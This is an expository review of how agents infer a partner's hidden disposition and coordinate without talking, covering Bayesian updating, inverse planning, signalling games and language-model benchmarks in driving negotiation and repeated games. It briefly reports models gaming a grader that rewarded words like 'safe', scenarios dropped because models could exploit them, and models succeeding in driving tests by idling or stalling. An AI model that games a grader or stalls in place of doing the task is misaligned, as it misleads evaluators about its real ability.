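# Inferring another agent's hidden disposition and coordinating without communication: the evidence on language models

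## How behaviour reveals a hidden disposition, and why that is not enough to coordinate

Coordination without communication is the problem of acting well alongside someone whose intentions one cannot see and to whom one cannot speak. Two people walking toward each other in a narrow corridor pass smoothly if both step to their own right or both to their own left, and otherwise they block each other. Drivers at a junction without signs face the same problem with more at stake, as do bargainers who may exchange only offers and people playing card games that forbid talking. Researchers have recently put language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in such situations because these models increasingly have to act alongside people and alongside other programs that nobody designed to work with them.

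Two people walking towards each other in a corridor sometimes step the same way, stop, and step the same way again. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015) tracked 17 pairs of walkers with motion capture. In one task each walker had to judge what the other would do, and in a control task the experimenters had fixed the avoiding direction beforehand. The hesitation showed up as a difference between the two tasks. Neither person in such a corridor wants a collision, and each can be quite sure that the other doesn't either. But even perfect inference about the other's character can leave the coordination problem unsolved, because the walkers still have to settle on two actions that fit together.

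Two agents who share a bias can coordinate more often without learning anything about each other. *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* (Helbing, 1991) describes walkers who each try the right with probability p and the left with probability 1 − p. Two walkers get past each other when their choices match, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is one half, they succeed half the time and need two attempts on average. If both choose the right four times in five, they succeed 68% of the time and need about one and a half attempts.

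Pedestrians in the same place tend to share a preference for which side to pass on. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) had forty people walk along a corridor in Bordeaux, either alone, past someone standing still, or toward someone walking the other way. Walkers slightly favoured the right when passing a standing person, who had no choice to make, and favoured it much more strongly when both people were moving and had to adjust to each other. In the French corridor, 81% passed on the right. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, a virtual-reality replication in Switzerland, reported a share above 95%, though with a different population. Pedestrians in Japan prefer the left. Moussaïd and colleagues doubt that bodies or traffic laws explain these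 preferences, since people in parts of Britain walk on the right and drive on the left. They interpret the preference as a self-reinforcing habit, because whichever side most people happen to favour becomes the better side to choose.

A *convention* is a shared rule for reading or choosing actions that works only because both sides follow it. An agent is anyone or anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program. A *disposition*, or *type*, is a lasting hidden property of an agent that shapes how it acts, such as being committed to going first or ready to yield. Dispositions are one reason for *partial observability*, which means that each agent sees only part of the situation. A hand of cards facing away from the agent is another. An agent can still hold a *belief* about what it cannot see, meaning a probability distribution over the possibilities. It can revise that belief after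 an *implicit signal*, which is an action, offer or delay from which an observer learns something even though nobody has sent a message with an agreed meaning.

### Updating a belief from behaviour

The standard tool for the revision is Bayes' rule, and its simplest form uses odds. For two possible types, say cooperative and selfish,

odds after the action = odds before × P(action | cooperative) / P(action | selfish).

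The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the action would be from each type.

Suppose a cooperative partner plays A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while a selfish partner plays A only 30% of the time. Each A multiplies the odds that the partner is cooperative by 0.8/0.3, about 2.67, and each B multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, about 0.29. If an observer starts from even odds and sees A, A, B, the odds go from 1 to 2.67, then to 7.11, then down to about 2.03 to 1. As probabilities, these are 50%, 73%, 88% and 67%. A B lowers the odds by a larger factor than an A raises them, so seeing one of each leaves the observer slightly more suspicious than before. If the partner is cooperative, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.7 per move on geometric average, so it takes around six moves to reach 19 to 1, or 95%.

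The observer's best action depends on the stakes as well as on its belief about the partner. If it is 67% confident that the partner is the cooperative type, the chance that the partner plays A next is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 64%. Suppose A means yielding at a junction, and the observer can either wait, which scores zero, or drive on, which gains one point if the other car yields and loses ten if it does not. Driving on is better than waiting only if the other car yields with a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, so the observer should wait. It should wait even if it were certain that the partner was the cooperative type, because that type yields only 80% of the time.

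### Where the likelihoods come from

The example supplied the figures of 80% and 30%. Outside textbooks nobody hands them over, and an observer often has to interpret an action it has never seen before. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people get the likelihoods from an assumption of rough good sense. Planning starts from a goal and works out actions. Inverse planning starts from actions and works back to a goal. The observer supposes that the other agent is acting more or less efficiently for some goal, and then asks which goal best explains what it did:

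P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

To fill in the middle term, the observer imagines planning for each candidate goal and works out the expected cost of each possible move. Moves with a lower expected cost count as more probable, and a parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks them. At β = 2, a move that saves one unit of expected cost is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the alternative. A low β allows for agents that often make mistakes, but it spreads probability so evenly across moves that the model fits most behaviour only passably.

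Baker and colleagues tested this on 16 people, who watched a dot travel through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused at chosen points so they could rate how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal. In one layout, a wall stood between the dot and both A and B, and the shortest path to either went around it. People gave A and B similar probabilities while the dot was rounding the wall, but could tell which it was heading for one step later. The experimenters then cut a gap in the wall and showed the same detour again. This time people rated B less likely early on, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap, so the evidence an action provides depends on what else the agent could have done.

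The version of the model that matched people best in this experiment also allowed goals to change along the way. When the dot that had gone the long way round turned toward B after all, people immediately switched their guess to B, and the model reproduced this switch by treating the turn as a change of goal. An observer that allows for such changes has to give older evidence less weight, so it will take longer to become sure.

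Behaviour can still be ambiguous, because one act can serve several goals. Baker and colleagues give the example of a chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which is an equally sensible step toward a frittata or a soufflé. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, and an observer's belief should hardly change. Hidden beliefs add to the ambiguity. In a task that Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) built for *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, someone walks past a Chinese restaurant to a room from which they can see a Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the walk suggests that the person likes Japanese food best but did not know about the closure until they saw the restaurant. If it was open, the same walk fits no firm preference. To tell these cases apart, an observer must track what the person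 could see and when, as well as how they moved.

### Acting for an observer

Unlike the agents in those mazes, an agent that knows it is being watched may choose its actions partly for what observers will infer from them. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies this idea to animated characters, whose movements have to lead a viewer to infer the intended goal. Partners in a joint task do something similar without being asked. According to work cited in *Synchrony in Joint Action Is Directed by Each Participant's Motor Control System*, people who must time their key presses to match a partner's make their own timing less variable, which makes them easier to predict. An agent can also use the same skill to mislead a rival.

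Economists use *signalling games* to study when behaviour reveals a hidden disposition. One player has a private type and chooses an action. Another player sees the action but not the type, and then responds. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a *separating* equilibrium, different types act differently, so the action reveals the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types act alike and the observer learns nothing about the type. Which one arises usually depends on how much a player loses by imitating another type. Suppose a selfish player earns two points less by playing A than by playing B. If a reputation for being cooperative will earn it five points later, it will play A. If the reputation will earn it only one point, it will play B, and seeing a player choose A is then good evidence that the player is cooperative.

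Imitation can badly mislead an observer who does not allow for it. If the selfish type described above plays A 80% of the time while it is being watched, as often as the cooperative type does, the true likelihood ratio for A is one and the odds should stay even however many times the partner plays A. An observer who still assumes that the selfish type plays A 30% of the time will, after five plays of A in a row, put the odds that its partner is cooperative at about 135 to 1. Bayes' rule does not prevent this error, because the observer is applying it correctly to the wrong likelihoods.

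### Why mutual prediction goes in circles

In all these cases, only one agent is trying to infer the other's disposition. In the corridor both are, and Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022) argue in *The Paradox of Social Interaction* that this changes the problem completely. In their example, an author passes a friend a copy of her new book, and he has to infer whether she is giving it to him or only showing it. But what she can sensibly intend depends on how she expects him to take it, and how he takes it depends on what he thinks she expects. Inverse planning works well for someone watching a stranger from a window. When two people apply it to each other, each person's plan has to be known before the other's can be computed.

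Assuming that people think only two or three steps deep ends the regress but, Chater and colleagues argue, does little for coordination. Someone who tries to do what her friend thinks she will do must first know what he thinks she will do, which is at least as hard as making up her own mind. Game theorists instead ask only that the two plans be consistent. That doesn't settle on one interpretation, because the plans are consistent if both people take the book to be a gift, and also if both take it to be a loan for two minutes. A hint, such as waving the book over casually, doesn't solve the problem either, because it works only if both people interpret it the same way, and they now have to coordinate on that.

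One proposed account of how people coordinate without communicating is virtual bargaining, in which each party asks what the two *would* agree on if they could talk, and then does it. This must rest on common ground, meaning things both know, know that the other knows, and so on. Suppose two diners want the same chair with a sea view. Both may know that one of them lives far inland and hardly ever sees the sea, but if neither knows that the other knows this, the inland visitor still cannot simply take the chair.

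This seems right as a criticism of mind-reading, but it is less clear that virtual bargaining is needed as often as Chater and colleagues suggest. Bordeaux pedestrians manage with a habit, and Chater and colleagues allow that people can take the rules of the road from a shared culture. Sometimes one option stands out (a *focal point*), like the Eiffel Tower to two people who must meet in Paris but haven't named a place. In the hard cases, where there is no habit and no option stands out, virtual bargaining doesn't help two strangers who imagine different bargains.

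### Partners who have never met

Computer scientists typically model such problems as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. At each step, every agent receives its own partial view of the state of the world and chooses an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The agents' actions and chance together determine the next state, and the team receives one common reward. The process is decentralised because nobody pools the agents' views. Unless the game includes a channel for messages, one agent can learn what another has seen only from what the other then does. When each agent has its own reward, the model is called a partially observable stochastic game, and agents may then have reason to bluff.

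A designer who builds a whole team can settle its conventions in advance. In *ad hoc teamwork*, a term Stone and colleagues introduced in 2010, an agent has to work well with teammates it has never met, without any prior arrangement. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) follows a common approach to this problem, which assumes that the teammate belongs to one of a short list of types and prepares a good response to each. The agent watches for a while, decides on a type, and switches to the matching response. Watching longer makes the judgement more reliable but leaves the team less time to benefit from it. The approach also doesn't account for partners outside the list. If the list has five types and the partner is of a sixth, the probabilities the agent assigns to the five still add up to 100%.

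How well an agent coordinates therefore depends heavily on the partner it is tested with. In *self-play*, experimenters pair it with a copy of itself. In *cross-play*, they pair it with a partner developed independently. If many laboratories each trained a pair of corridor robots, and half the pairs happened to settle on the right and half on the left, every robot would score 100% in self-play. In cross-play between laboratories, about half the meetings would end in a collision, even though the robots were just as skilled as before. Coordinating with an independently developed partner at the first meeting, without joint training or prior agreement, is called *zero-shot coordination*, and researchers have devised learning rules to encourage it.

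Language models complicate the contrast a little, because two copies of one model have usually never practised together but share many habits from the same training. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) pair a model first with its own copy and then with other models, in a task where each of two agents holds half of a maze map. The agents can talk, but they still need to coordinate on conventions, since one may give a position as row and column while the other reads it as column and row.

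### What a language-model agent sees, and two ways to test it

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A *language-model agent* is such a model run in a loop by an ordinary program. Each turn, the program describes the situation in words, the model writes a reply, and the program picks out the chosen move, carries it out and adds the outcome to the next description. The model itself usually doesn't change between rounds, so whatever it learns about a partner has to come from the record of earlier rounds in that description.

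Researchers first have to turn the game into text. Gelpí and colleagues list the rooms, the permitted moves and the rooms from which each restaurant is visible, then state at each step where the walker is and what it can see. Davidson and colleagues print the maze as a grid of symbols, with question marks over the hidden cells. Raw movement is harder to put into text. Wallace and colleagues, whose agents share a simulated kitchen, count things such as how long a teammate lingers at the plates, then put the counts into sentences. These choices affect what a test can show, because the model cannot use a hesitation as evidence if the text leaves it out. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues pick the counts that best separate the types, so much of the inference is done before the model reads the text.

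A program can also do some of the inference. In Gelpí and colleagues' method, the model estimates how probable each action would be under each hypothesis, and in the full version ordinary code applies Bayes' rule. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps four guesses about a person's state of mind, written as sentences. The model grades how well each guess accounts for what the person did, from "very likely" down to "very unlikely". The program turns these grades into weights and drops weak guesses when too few guesses hold most of the weight.

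All of this concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what another agent knows, wants or intends, and to use that to predict its behaviour. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that most tests of theory of mind in language models measure only the prediction. We assume that a person who correctly predicts what a partner will do will also use the prediction, but they argue that this needs checking with a language model. They therefore separate *literal* theory of mind, predicting another agent's behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between them a knowing-doing gap.

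Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by asking the model for the partner's next action and counting its errors. They measure functional theory of mind by *regret*, the total reward that the best possible response to this partner would have earned over all the rounds minus the total the agent earned. In their simplest example, the agent plays a hundred rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always plays Rock, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Playing Paper every time earns 100 points. An agent that mixes its three moves evenly earns about zero, a regret of about one point per round, even if it correctly answers "Rock" whenever it is asked for the opponent's next move. Mixing evenly is the equilibrium of the game and the safest choice against an unknown opponent, but it forgoes reward once the agent can predict what the opponent will play.

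Riemer and colleagues add a third quantity, the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best reply to the model's own predictions. The model's actual regret minus this quantity is the *belief-action gap*, which measures how much worse an agent does than it could by acting on its own belief about another agent. Computing the gap requires knowing what the best response would have been, which is why many studies use a *scripted partner*, one that follows fixed rules the experimenter knows. But a scripted partner doesn't try to predict anyone, so the circle that Chater and colleagues describe never starts.

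Good results do not prove that an agent understands its partner either. An agent that tries random moves until one wins, then repeats that move forever, will beat the Rock player almost perfectly without predicting anything. Riemer and colleagues accept this. They care whether the agent adapts, and leave open whether it uses an explicit model of its partner to do so.

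## Right of way in traffic: reading whether another road user will yield

When two cars reach an unmarked T-junction at the same moment, one has to go first, and the drivers cannot ask each other who it will be. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests language models on this encounter and two similar ones. In each episode, a simulator gives the other road user a fixed disposition, such as committed to driving through or ready to yield. The model is not told the disposition and has to infer it from how the other road user moves, then act in time.

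On each turn, the model receives a plain-English description of the two parties' positions, speeds and recent behaviour, such as whether the other car is braking. It returns its reasoning, an acceleration, a steering value and a manoeuvre such as proceed, yield or stop. The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the model makes a new decision every five steps, or half a second. Self-driving software is similarly divided between a planner and a controller, and the planner revises its plan far less often than the controller adjusts the speed. If a reply is malformed, the program uses a cautious action instead. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, collides or runs out of time.

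In other tests of this skill, the model answers a single question. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, a model watches a two-second video clip and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross or yield within the next second. Its answer can't affect what the pedestrian does. At Kumar's junction, however, the other car reacts to the agent, and a car that will yield may look exactly like a committed one until the agent comes close enough to make it brake. The agent's actions on the first two turns therefore affect the evidence it has on the third.

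### Three encounters and the games they resemble

Kumar compares the junction to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver does best by going while the other yields and somewhat worse by yielding, but if both go, they crash. The agent should yield to a car that is committed to going, and go when the other car yields.

In the second scenario, a pedestrian lurches toward the road and then either crosses or stops short. The car must brake for someone who is crossing, but it must also move on after a feint, because standing still until time runs out counts as a failure. Kumar calls this a signalling game, but the likeness is loose because the simulated pedestrian gains nothing from a feint. In a real signalling game, someone who bluffs has something to gain, and an observer can use that to work out when to expect a bluff.

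The merge resembles a coordination game, in which both sides do well if their choices fit together. The agent joins a lane from a slip road and controls only its speed, because the simulator computes its sideways position. If the vehicle already in the lane opens a gap, the agent can merge ahead of it, but if that vehicle closes up, the agent should slow down and merge behind.

No fixed habit works in any of these scenarios. Over 200 episodes of each, an agent that always went succeeded 50% of the time at the junction, 61% with the pedestrian and 64% at the merge, and collided in the rest. An agent that always stopped never reached its goal, and it still collided in 52% of episodes at the junction, 19% with the pedestrian and 64% at the merge. Kumar wrote a scripted expert, a short set of rules that respond to what the other road user does. At the junction it creeps forward, watches how the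 other car reacts, and then goes or gives way. It succeeded in 89% of episodes there and in every episode of the other two scenarios.

Whenever the code changes, automatic checks confirm that the expert still beats every fixed habit and that the text does not reveal the hidden disposition. Kumar dropped several other scenarios, including a four-way stop and a parking lot, because a model could exploit them or grading them was trivial.

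### When to go and when to wait

A small calculation shows what the agent has to weigh at the junction. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Kumar. Suppose that getting through is worth +1 and a collision −1, and that waiting is worth 0.5, because a driver who waits will probably still get through later. If the other car yields with probability p, going is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

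This is more than 0.5 only if p is above 75%. Before the other car has done anything informative, p is 50%, so the agent should wait.

Now suppose the other car brakes, as 80% of yielders but only 10% of committed drivers do at this point. Bayes' rule multiplies the even odds that the driver is a yielder by 0.8/0.1, giving odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The expected value of going is now 0.78, so the agent should go.

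But suppose that 60% of committed drivers bluff by touching the brakes. The same braking then raises the odds that the driver will yield to only 0.8/0.6, or 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of 57%. Going is worth 0.14, and the agent should wait. A full stop would be better evidence. If 70% of the yielders that braked then stop completely, but only 5% of the bluffers do, a full stop multiplies the odds by another 14, to about 19 to 1, or 95%, and the agent can go.

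The 75% threshold depends on the value of waiting. If waiting is worth w, the agent should go once p exceeds (1 + w)/2. For a driver with nothing to gain from waiting, the threshold is 50%, so the 57% that followed the possible bluff is enough. Two agents with the same belief about the other car can therefore reasonably act differently, and an agent that waits too long may be overestimating the value of waiting rather than misreading the other driver. In Kumar's environment, waiting is worth little unless the agent eventually goes. Judging by the always-stop policy's average rewards, an episode that ends in a stall without a collision earns roughly 0.2.

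An agent can also act to get better evidence, which is why Kumar's expert creeps forward. Human drivers seem to do something similar. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) fits models of driver behaviour to human lane changes, and the model with no reward for drawing information out of the other driver has the worst fit.

### Why noise did not make the task harder

Kumar first tried to make the task harder by adding random error to the behavioural cue at every step, but DeepSeek's score stayed the same as the noise increased. Independent errors cancel out over several turns, and a language model still has the earlier cues in its context. For example, if each report of whether the other car is braking were right only 70% of the time, the majority of nine such reports would be right about 90% of the time.

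The successful approach changed when the evidence arrives and how far the agent can rely on it. With *delayed disclosure*, cars that will yield and cars that won't approach the junction in the same way until the agent is close. Until then the likelihood ratio is one, so the agent gains nothing by remembering or averaging its observations and can only approach slowly enough to be able to stop.

With *bluffing*, the other car begins by doing the opposite of what it intends. A committed car brakes gently, as a yielder would, then drives on as soon as the agent pulls out. The agent learns no more from observing the braking nine times than from observing it once, because all nine observations come from a single decision to bluff. It has to wait for something bluffers don't do, which in this environment is stopping.

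### Grading the move and not the explanation

Each episode gets two scores. The reward depends on the outcome: −1 for a collision, about +1 for reaching the goal cleanly (with small adjustments for efficiency and comfort), and a value in between for partial progress. *Decision correctness* compares the manoeuvres the agent chose with the other road user's hidden disposition, which the grading program looks up in the simulator.

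The model gets no credit on either score for its stated reasoning. An early prototype gave a bonus for reasoning that contained words such as "safe" and "yield", but a model could earn it just by using those words. Now, giving way to a committed car gets full credit for the decision even if the model explains nothing, and pulling out in front of one gets no credit even if the model has described the other driver perceptively.

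Kumar treats decision correctness as a measure of theory of mind, but it measures only what the agent does. The difference between decision correctness and success shows how often an agent chooses a suitable manoeuvre and then fails to complete it, for example because it moves too late. This difference is not the belief-action gap, because Kumar does not ask the model how likely the other car is to yield, whereas Riemer and colleagues ask for a prediction in their games.

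### How six models did

Kumar ran six models on 200 episodes of each scenario at the easiest difficulty. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the models. The last column shows decision correctness at the junction.

| Agent | Average | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Right manoeuvre at junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 68 | 83 (78–88) | 71 (65–77) | 50 (43–57) | 83 |
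| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 96 (93–98) | 49 (42–56) | 56 (49–63) | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 92 (88–95) | 44 (37–51) | 50 (43–57) | 98 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56 | 98 (96–100) | 17 (12–22) | 52 (45–58) | 99 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 56 | 58 (52–66) | 58 (52–65) | 50 (43–57) | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47 | 41 (34–47) | 62 (56–69) | 39 (33–46) | 41 |
| Scripted expert | 96 | 89 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Always go | 58 | 50 | 61 | 64 | – |
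| Random actions | 59 | 51 | 61 | 64 | – |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

At the junction, three of the models did very well, and DeepSeek and Gemini beat the expert. The detailed results for the scripted policies give the expert 89%, with collisions in the remaining 11%, although Kumar at one point lists it at 100% and writes that no model reaches its level. The expert does lead in the other two scenarios. The junction is also fairly easy at this level, because the models are told whether the other car is braking and no driver bluffs. An agent that waits until the other car has either passed or stopped should do well without inferring much about its driver.

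DeepSeek, the best model at the junction, was by far the worst with the pedestrian. It seldom hit anyone, but it ran out of time in 65% of episodes. In one recorded run it braked for a feint and then edged forward without ever clearing the crossing. Its manoeuvres matched the pedestrian's intention 47% of the time, but its success rate was only 17%. Qwen braked while the pedestrian was in the lane and then drove on.

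Kumar suggests that each model has a kind of temperament, more polite or more assertive, that carries over between scenarios. Most of the figures fit this. The smallest Llama came last at the junction and second with the pedestrian. Qwen did reasonably well in both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Other driving tests have also found excess caution. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), language models drove on simulated highways, and one reached a success rate of 94%, but the models often succeeded by slowing down or idling, which kept them away from other vehicles.

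Mistral chose the right manoeuvre at the junction 92% of the time but got through only 58% of the time. No other model showed this gap there. Kumar takes this to mean that the model correctly predicted what the other car would do but couldn't use that prediction to complete the manoeuvre.

In Kumar's junction results for the harder tiers, Qwen's success fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 90% to 60% once the other car could bluff, while Gemini stayed near 100%. Kumar infers that Gemini waits for a committed signal and the other two follow the first cue they get. This may well be right, but Kumar gives no sample sizes or intervals for these figures, and the 90% starting scores differ from the main results, in which DeepSeek scored 98% and Qwen 83%. The figures are good evidence that bluffing can expose weaknesses in a model that seemed competent, but poor evidence for ranking the three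 models.

### What the merge measures

The merge is the weakest of the three scenarios. A strategy of always going succeeds 64% of the time, more often than any of the six models, though the difference from Gemini could be due to chance. Kumar describes all six models as clustered between 50% and 56%, but the smallest Llama succeeds only 39% of the time.

Another of Kumar's fixed policies, which drives cautiously whatever the other vehicle does, succeeded in 36% of merges and collided in 64%, the reverse of the results for always going. So an assertive habit seems to work in nearly two thirds of episodes and a cautious habit in the rest. An agent that chose between the two at random, with equal probability, would succeed half the time (0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 36%), which is almost exactly the success rate of most of the models. If the models are in effect choosing at random, they are making almost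 no use of the other vehicle's behaviour. Kumar suspects that they lack one particular tactic, slowing down to merge behind a committed vehicle, and considers a redesign of this scenario the most useful next step.

The average scores also need careful reading. The best, Qwen's 68%, is only about ten points above what an agent would get by always going, and three of the six models score below that level. Averaging also hides large differences within a single model's results, such as DeepSeek's 98% and 17%.

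A single author designed this environment, wrote both the opponents and the expert, and ran the models. No one seems to have repeated the study or run the strongest current models on it. The six models in the table are small or fairly old, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The models also had an easier task than a driver in some respects, because the text described what a driver would have to see and the simulated clock did not run while they worked out a reply. Kumar accepts the restriction to text in order to isolate one skill, which seems reasonable.

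The scripted opponents are a more serious limitation because, unlike people, they learn nothing about the agent from one episode to the next. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes how pedestrians learn that they can step in front of a vehicle that always gives way at any time, and the vehicle ends up hardly moving. Whether a pedestrian is committed to crossing or ready to yield then depends partly on the car's policy.

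### Partners that respond

Soni and Fox propose a vehicle that plays chicken with pedestrians. As it approaches a pedestrian, it repeatedly chooses whether to go fast or slow. It becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but it always keeps some probability of not yielding, so pushing in front of it always carries some risk. Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle that ran this way, at no more than 0.2 metres per second. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts.

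The best fit, however, implied that participants would give up only about three seconds to avoid a collision. Soni and Fox think people may have been protecting their personal space as well as avoiding an impact. The safety arrangements probably mattered too, because a passenger could cut the power at any moment. After the three emergency stops that the passenger had to make, the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing these arrangements.

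Language models have also been tested with partners that respond to them. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had two copies of the same model each drive a car on a Y-shaped track whose arms merged into one lane. Neither car had right of way, and the copies could not communicate. Once a second, each copy received the speeds, distances and recent movements and returned a plan of accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator carried out the first acceleration in each plan. Mohammad and colleagues compared 110 such trials per model with data from pairs of people given the same starting conditions in a driving simulator.

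OpenAI's o3 never collided, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collided in 25% of trials and people in 3%. In trials without a collision, o3 left an average gap of 9.3 metres at the merge. Gemini's average was 3.8 metres, close to the 3.9 metres for people despite its higher collision rate. With o3, both cars changed speed substantially in 95% of trials. With people, both did so in about half of trials, and in the rest at most one driver did.

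o3 and Gemini also differed from people in how they settled who went first. For a given difference in arrival times at the merge, a car is further away if it is going faster. People were less likely to go first in the faster car, so they seem to have given some weight to which car was visibly nearer. Speed had no clear effect with o3, and with Gemini the faster car was more likely to go first.

The researchers assigned no hidden type in these experiments, so nobody can say what a model should have inferred. The aim was to imitate human drivers, and the prompt asked for human-like driving. Gemini's collision rate fell to 15% when Mohammad and colleagues removed that request, and rose to 38% when they removed the record of recent movements. The prompt's wording therefore matters a great deal, but the rise suggests that the model was partly using how the cars had been moving. Some collisions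 may also have happened because two copies of a model with mirrored information can easily make the same choice at the same moment.

### Does it help to predict the other side first?

If models go wrong because they don't think about the other road user, telling them to do so should help. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing and each player controls only speed. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. The first player across gains 50. If they collide, the vehicle's player ends with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150, whatever they had before. Ninety-six people played 3,456 rounds against each other.

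Yang and colleagues then had a language model take over one player for two seconds at each of 6,924 moments from these rounds, while the other player moved as recorded. A neural network trained on the human rounds estimated the resulting chances of a collision and of the model's player crossing first. Three of the five small models tested (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) raised the risk of collision above the human level without becoming more likely to cross first. Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite was more likely than people to cross first but also raised the risk of collision. GPT-5.4 Mini was safer than people but less likely to cross first.

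Asking the models to predict the opponent's movement over the next second before choosing a speed changed almost nothing. DeepSeek held a steady speed in 67% of decisions without the instruction and in 70% with it. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of deliberation doesn't carry over from turn-based games to fast interactions. Their set-up may partly explain the result, because all the prompts required the model to reply with a single number and no other text, so it could not write down its prediction before choosing a speed. The opponent was also a recording, so it did not react to the model.

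Telling a model to fear collisions mostly made it give way more often. Llama 4 Maverick chose to slow down in 57% of its decisions, up from 39%, and across the models the chance of going first fell below the human level. The difference in how Kumar's models behaved at the junction and at the crossing shows the same trade-off between safety and progress.

The models did better with a longer prompt that asked them to keep the outcome predictable, give way to an assertive opponent, go ahead of a hesitant one, and consider who had the advantage. Because language models are too slow for live play, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt and had 24 new people play against the networks. With the longer prompt, the two sides' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the basic prompt and 43% higher than when two people played each other.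 It was only 12% higher than with the prompt that stressed collisions.

Not all of this can be credited to better reading of the opponent. The longer prompt came with running figures for how uncertain the outcome was and how aggressive each side was being, so a program had already done part of the inference. It also included instructions to speed up if starting with an advantage, and later in the round to be more assertive as the vehicle and more yielding as the pedestrian. These instructions are close to a convention about who goes first, which can work without reading the opponent.

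### Keeping a belief from one moment to the next

Engineers built driving software that estimates other drivers' dispositions well before researchers applied language models to the task. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a 2019 method for roundabouts and junctions that updates a belief about the other driver's type. The planner in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) keeps a probability for each value of a hidden parameter of the other car. After every step, it infers the other driver's action from the change in speed and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

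Such methods can handle a merge like Kumar's. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) must predict whether an approaching vehicle will make room for a car joining from a ramp. It had no collisions in 20 runs, while a baseline that overestimated the other driver's cooperation collided in two. It also merged in about 8 seconds on average, compared with 11.5 for the baseline, so it was not simply more cautious.

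Language models sometimes receive information that a silent encounter would not provide. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one to interpret other drivers at a left turn without signals, but the model's input includes explicit statements of what each party intends. *DriveMind* (2026), by Shi, Chen and colleagues, is closer to a silent encounter. They argue that models which take in images and text usually start afresh at every frame and settle too early on one explanation of an ambiguous scene. Their system keeps several explanations and reweights them as new frames arrive. On the driving benchmark Bench2Drive, this raised the success rate from 41% to 54% with the rest of the system unchanged, and merging and giving way were among the skills that improved. The benchmark covers driving in general, so the overall gain can't be attributed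 to better judgements about who will yield.

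## Repeated games against an unknown type: what models infer and what they do with it

In a repeated game, the same two players meet round after round, so each can gather evidence about the other. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used such games to compare what a model's internal state contains about its opponent, what the model reports when asked, and how it plays.

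Sobotka and colleagues wanted to examine the models' internal numbers, so they chose three that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

### The games

In the main game, two players simultaneously choose A or B, and the pair of choices determines what each earns. The model sees the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds, and must reply with a single letter. Its opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the experimenters draw at random and keep hidden. The model cannot change that probability, so the game tests inference and response more than mutual coordination.

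Suppose choosing A earns the model 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while choosing B earns it 3 points if the opponent plays A and 6 if the opponent plays B. If the opponent plays A with probability q, choosing A earns an average of 2 + 6q points and choosing B earns an average of 6 − 3q. The model should choose A if q is above 4/9, or about 44%. If the opponent has played A in seven of ten rounds, q is probably above that.

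The model doesn't need this calculation in every game. Sobotka and colleagues draw each payoff independently between 0 and 10, and in half of all such games one action is better for the model whatever the opponent does. Their sample prompt shows one of these games, since B earns more than A against either move.

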